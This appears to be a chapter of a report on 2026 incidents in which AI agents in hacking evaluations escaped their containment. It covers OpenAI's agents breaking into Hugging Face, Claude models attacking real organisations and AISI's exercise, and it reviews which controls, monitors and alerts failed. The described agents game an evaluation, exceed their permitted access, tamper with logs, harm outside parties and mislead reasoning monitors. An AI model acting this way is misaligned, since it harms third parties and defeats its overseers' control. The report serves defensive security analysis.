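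### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's own agents. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI explains that it was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The research model did most of the damage.

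The agents ran in containers without direct internet access. They downloaded software through a package service inside OpenAI's network. The service could contact the internet, and many of the agents logged in to it with the same credential. Because agents in separate runs could write to the same storage, they began leaving one another notes there, and the notes grew into a message board.

| Date | What the agents did | How people responded |
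|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | An internal team noticed disallowed internet access and the message board at around this time |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over the service | An alert followed on 27 June, but staff on call advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | On 5 July responders found the compromise, took the service offline and revoked credentials |
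| 8 July | Reached the internet through the rebuilt service, a day after cyber evaluations had resumed | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July |
| 19 July | Extended their control over OpenAI's own systems | An alert led responders to stop the evaluation runs |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and took its first containment measures |

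The agents targeted Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might host material related to their test, not because they wanted to harm it. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which calls the whole intrusion an attempt to cheat the evaluation. According to OpenAI, ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. This is a good reason to set an alarm on tasks that run too long, even for an agent that only handles invoices.

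### Three alerts

The alert on 27 June came fairly quickly, within about a day of the agents gaining administrator rights. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The evaluation continued anyway, and OpenAI doesn't say why. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe systems, so the activity may have looked like ordinary work. A written rule to stop any run that leaves its assigned target would have been easier to apply.

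On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator-level takeover of the package service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, stopped giving new runs the shared credential and blocked the known weak points. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, and OpenAI let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents used it to reach the internet by another route. On 9 July the rebuilt service also issued anonymous access tokens valid for a year, rather than short-lived credentials that identify their holder.

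The repair fixed the specific flaws that responders had found, but untrusted agents could still reach a service with internet access, which was the larger weakness. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't yet know about the message board or grasp its importance, although other staff had seen it in May and June. It also concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have protected Hugging Face if OpenAI had restarted the evaluation after an equally narrow repair.

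The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July for unusual identity activity, the kind of event listed in the first rows of the accounts agent's alert table. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool, and took control of the machine running the package service.

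Detection took 11 and a half days from the first internet access through the rebuilt service, or almost 54 days from the earliest known access on 26 May. If the internal team's observation counts as detection, then detection was quick and containment took nearly eight weeks. Each description is accurate, so a single figure for "response time" gives little information.

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and most of the intrusion at Hugging Face also happened on a weekend. OpenAI doesn't blame weekend staffing. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

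OpenAI learned of its part in the attack partly by chance. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data were safe. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its responders had found among the agents' files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already revoked them in response to the attack. Notifying outsiders is usually a duty towards the victim, but here it also solved the investigation.

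### Which controls held

Several controls worked, though agents found a way around some of them.

| Control | What it stopped | What happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's block on direct outbound traffic | An agent that had taken over the machine beneath its sandbox still could not connect directly to the internet | The agent went through the package service |
| Hugging Face's limits on one machine's credentials | A GPT-5.6 Sol agent could not read stored secrets or list the wider system | Other agents obtained secrets with other credentials |
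| Isolation on Modal, a cloud service | Agents that took over one customer's application did not reach Modal's platform | They used that application as a base for attacking Hugging Face |
| Separate logs at OpenAI | Agents' observed attempts to tamper with records did not change what the monitors receive | Nobody acted on the records in time |

Isolation without limits on outbound traffic protects the host's owner better than it protects the rest of the internet. Modal has confirmed that its isolation held, which protected its other customers. Hugging Face was not protected, because the agents could still send traffic out of the application they controlled.

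The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They started on one machine and gained administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. An agent proposed a change to the company's source code, but nobody merged it.

### What OpenAI had switched off

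OpenAI ran the evaluation to find the models' maximum hacking ability, so it left out the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its products. The agents also lacked the products' standing instructions and the automated reviewer that checks actions in Codex. Some could work on a problem for much longer than OpenAI's public products allow.

The incident can't show how often a customer's agent would attempt an attack like the one on Hugging Face, or whether it would do so at all during routine work such as processing invoices. The research model was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol is a commercial model, but it ran with reduced safeguards.

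The case is much better evidence about everything outside the model than about the model itself. Assume-breach design depends on whether networks, credentials and responders can limit the harm when the model misbehaves, and OpenAI had in effect set up a test of this by removing the model's safeguards. OpenAI's isolation and response both failed. A company with a shared credential and an internal service that has too many permissions has the same weaknesses whichever model it uses.

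OpenAI argues that its production safeguards would have helped. These are the company's own claims, from experiments it ran after the incident:

- With the instructions and surrounding software of its products, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the test can fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI names ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in another, and calls the Codex experiments preliminary.
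- The automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.
- Its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The claims are plausible because the agents often stated explicitly in their reasoning what they were doing. But OpenAI knew what to look for when it ran these tests, and it gives no false-alarm rates. Paging staff also helps only if someone acts on the page, and staff had dismissed an earlier alert.

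### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and moved all agents in the affected research environment into micro virtual machines. At first it denied all outbound traffic. It also blocked the agents' access to the package service, which it later removed from that environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI's longer-term plan gives high-risk agents two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and another in the surrounding infrastructure, so a mistake in the first doesn't open the second. OpenAI is also adding tripwires (decoys that no legitimate program would touch) and using its own models to keep testing whether the barriers still work.

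Monitors now examine the reasoning and actions of agents in training and evaluation. OpenAI wants staff notified within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity. If the paged teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The responders on 27 June had confirmed that the activity was real, so under this rule they would probably have paused the evaluation. OpenAI is also building a mechanism to end a run automatically when nobody answers the page.

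OpenAI's main security lesson is that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must overlap and be independent of one another, because "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". The package service, for example, supplied software, carried the agents' messages and gave them a route to the internet, so compromising it defeated several protections at once.

### The other evaluation incidents

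OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open.

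Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and notified the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it could reach had noticed anything. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The public registry's security removed the package after about an hour, before Anthropic knew about it.

The first search missed a fourth incident, which took place in January 2026. According to Anthropic's later assessment, staff found it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incident as severe. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks that their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion and that they acted recklessly.

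Anthropic's tests of its own monitors complicate OpenAI's plan. The reviewer in auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents, and new monitors that can block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident with the malicious package, because they also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. A clerk who approves an invoice from the agent's summary can be misled in the same way. OpenAI's monitors also examine actions, which should help.

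The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in the same week. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused.

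AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so no agent had to escape. Its general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on 28 July, and staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI says dedicated live monitoring of the evaluation could have caught the behaviour sooner. It is adding such monitoring and will require a justification for internet access.

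Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. By subtraction, 9 of its 43 runs (21%) went wrong, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither rate is reliable, because later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible to complete within its limits.

### Comparing detection

The table also includes a case from ordinary work. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports that a coding assistant repeatedly opened a file to get one access token and sent the whole file, including production passwords, to an outside AI service. NordLayer, the security vendor that supplied the story, sells the product that observed the incident.

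| Incident | Control that failed | Who detected it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service, 26 June | Many agents shared one credential | OpenAI's security monitoring | About a day, but nobody stopped the agents |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, from 11 July | An internal service gave agents a route to the internet, and the victim's own systems let them spread | Hugging Face's monitoring, then OpenAI's | Two to five days at Hugging Face, eight at OpenAI |
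| Anthropic's three incidents, earliest in April | A test environment was open to the internet by mistake | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | The same | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | About seven months |
| AISI's exercise, 25–28 July | Internet access had no suitable limits | AISI's general security monitoring | Up to three days |
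| NordLayer's customer | One file held both the token the assistant needed and passwords it didn't | NordLayer's product | Up to three weeks |

In every evaluation incident, agents had more internet access than their testers intended or the task needed. General security monitoring or a later search of the records uncovered all of the incidents, and none was found by a monitor built to watch the agents as they worked. Live security monitoring found problems within days, while searches of old records took months, although some of that gap reflects when Anthropic decided to look.

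The longest delays came from failing to notice the problem or deciding that an alert didn't require a stop. Once someone decided to stop the agents, stopping them took far less time. AISI needed an hour, and OpenAI's responders began stopping runs on the day of the final alert. A faster off switch alone would therefore have made little difference in most of these cases.

In a letter, the office of US Rep. Casar complains that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism seems fair for the systems Anthropic had at the time, since the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It is less fair to the review, which found intrusions that the victims had missed.

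Two of the developers also depended on the same supplier, Irregular. OpenAI reports that one of its models exploited a real website in another Irregular test that was connected to the internet by mistake. Irregular paused the evaluations. A customer could have checked its own systems thoroughly and still missed this fault, so contracts should require testing companies to prove that the network is closed before each run.

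### The cases nobody has disclosed

More cases followed in the autumn. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that an agent got past the controls on a government health statistics portal but found no patient records. Townsend's *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (2026) describes an alleged breach in which an agent logged in, found a flaw and reached personal data. By 3 November, Carlson's *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (2026) had described another agent that altered a different organisation's database.

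None of these lists is a random sample. AI developers keep detailed records of evaluations and have lately been searching them, so evaluation incidents are probably overrepresented. An ordinary company whose agent misbehaves may not have such records or want to publicise the failure. The table also understates how long detection takes, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has detected.

Disclosure was largely voluntary in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, though the EU's AI Act might. An outside report revealed another OpenAI case, in which agents wrote to several websites. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define when and how it shares such incidents. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their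 own AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking into tens of thousands of agent-related breaches. If that unconfirmed figure is roughly right, the published cases are a tiny fraction of the total.

The company therefore can't use the table to work out how often an accounts agent will fail or which model is safest. It can get closer to an answer by recording every one of its own stops, false alarms and near misses, along with the number of tasks the agent completed. For example, twelve stops in a year would be hard to interpret without knowing that the agent had processed about 50,000 invoices.
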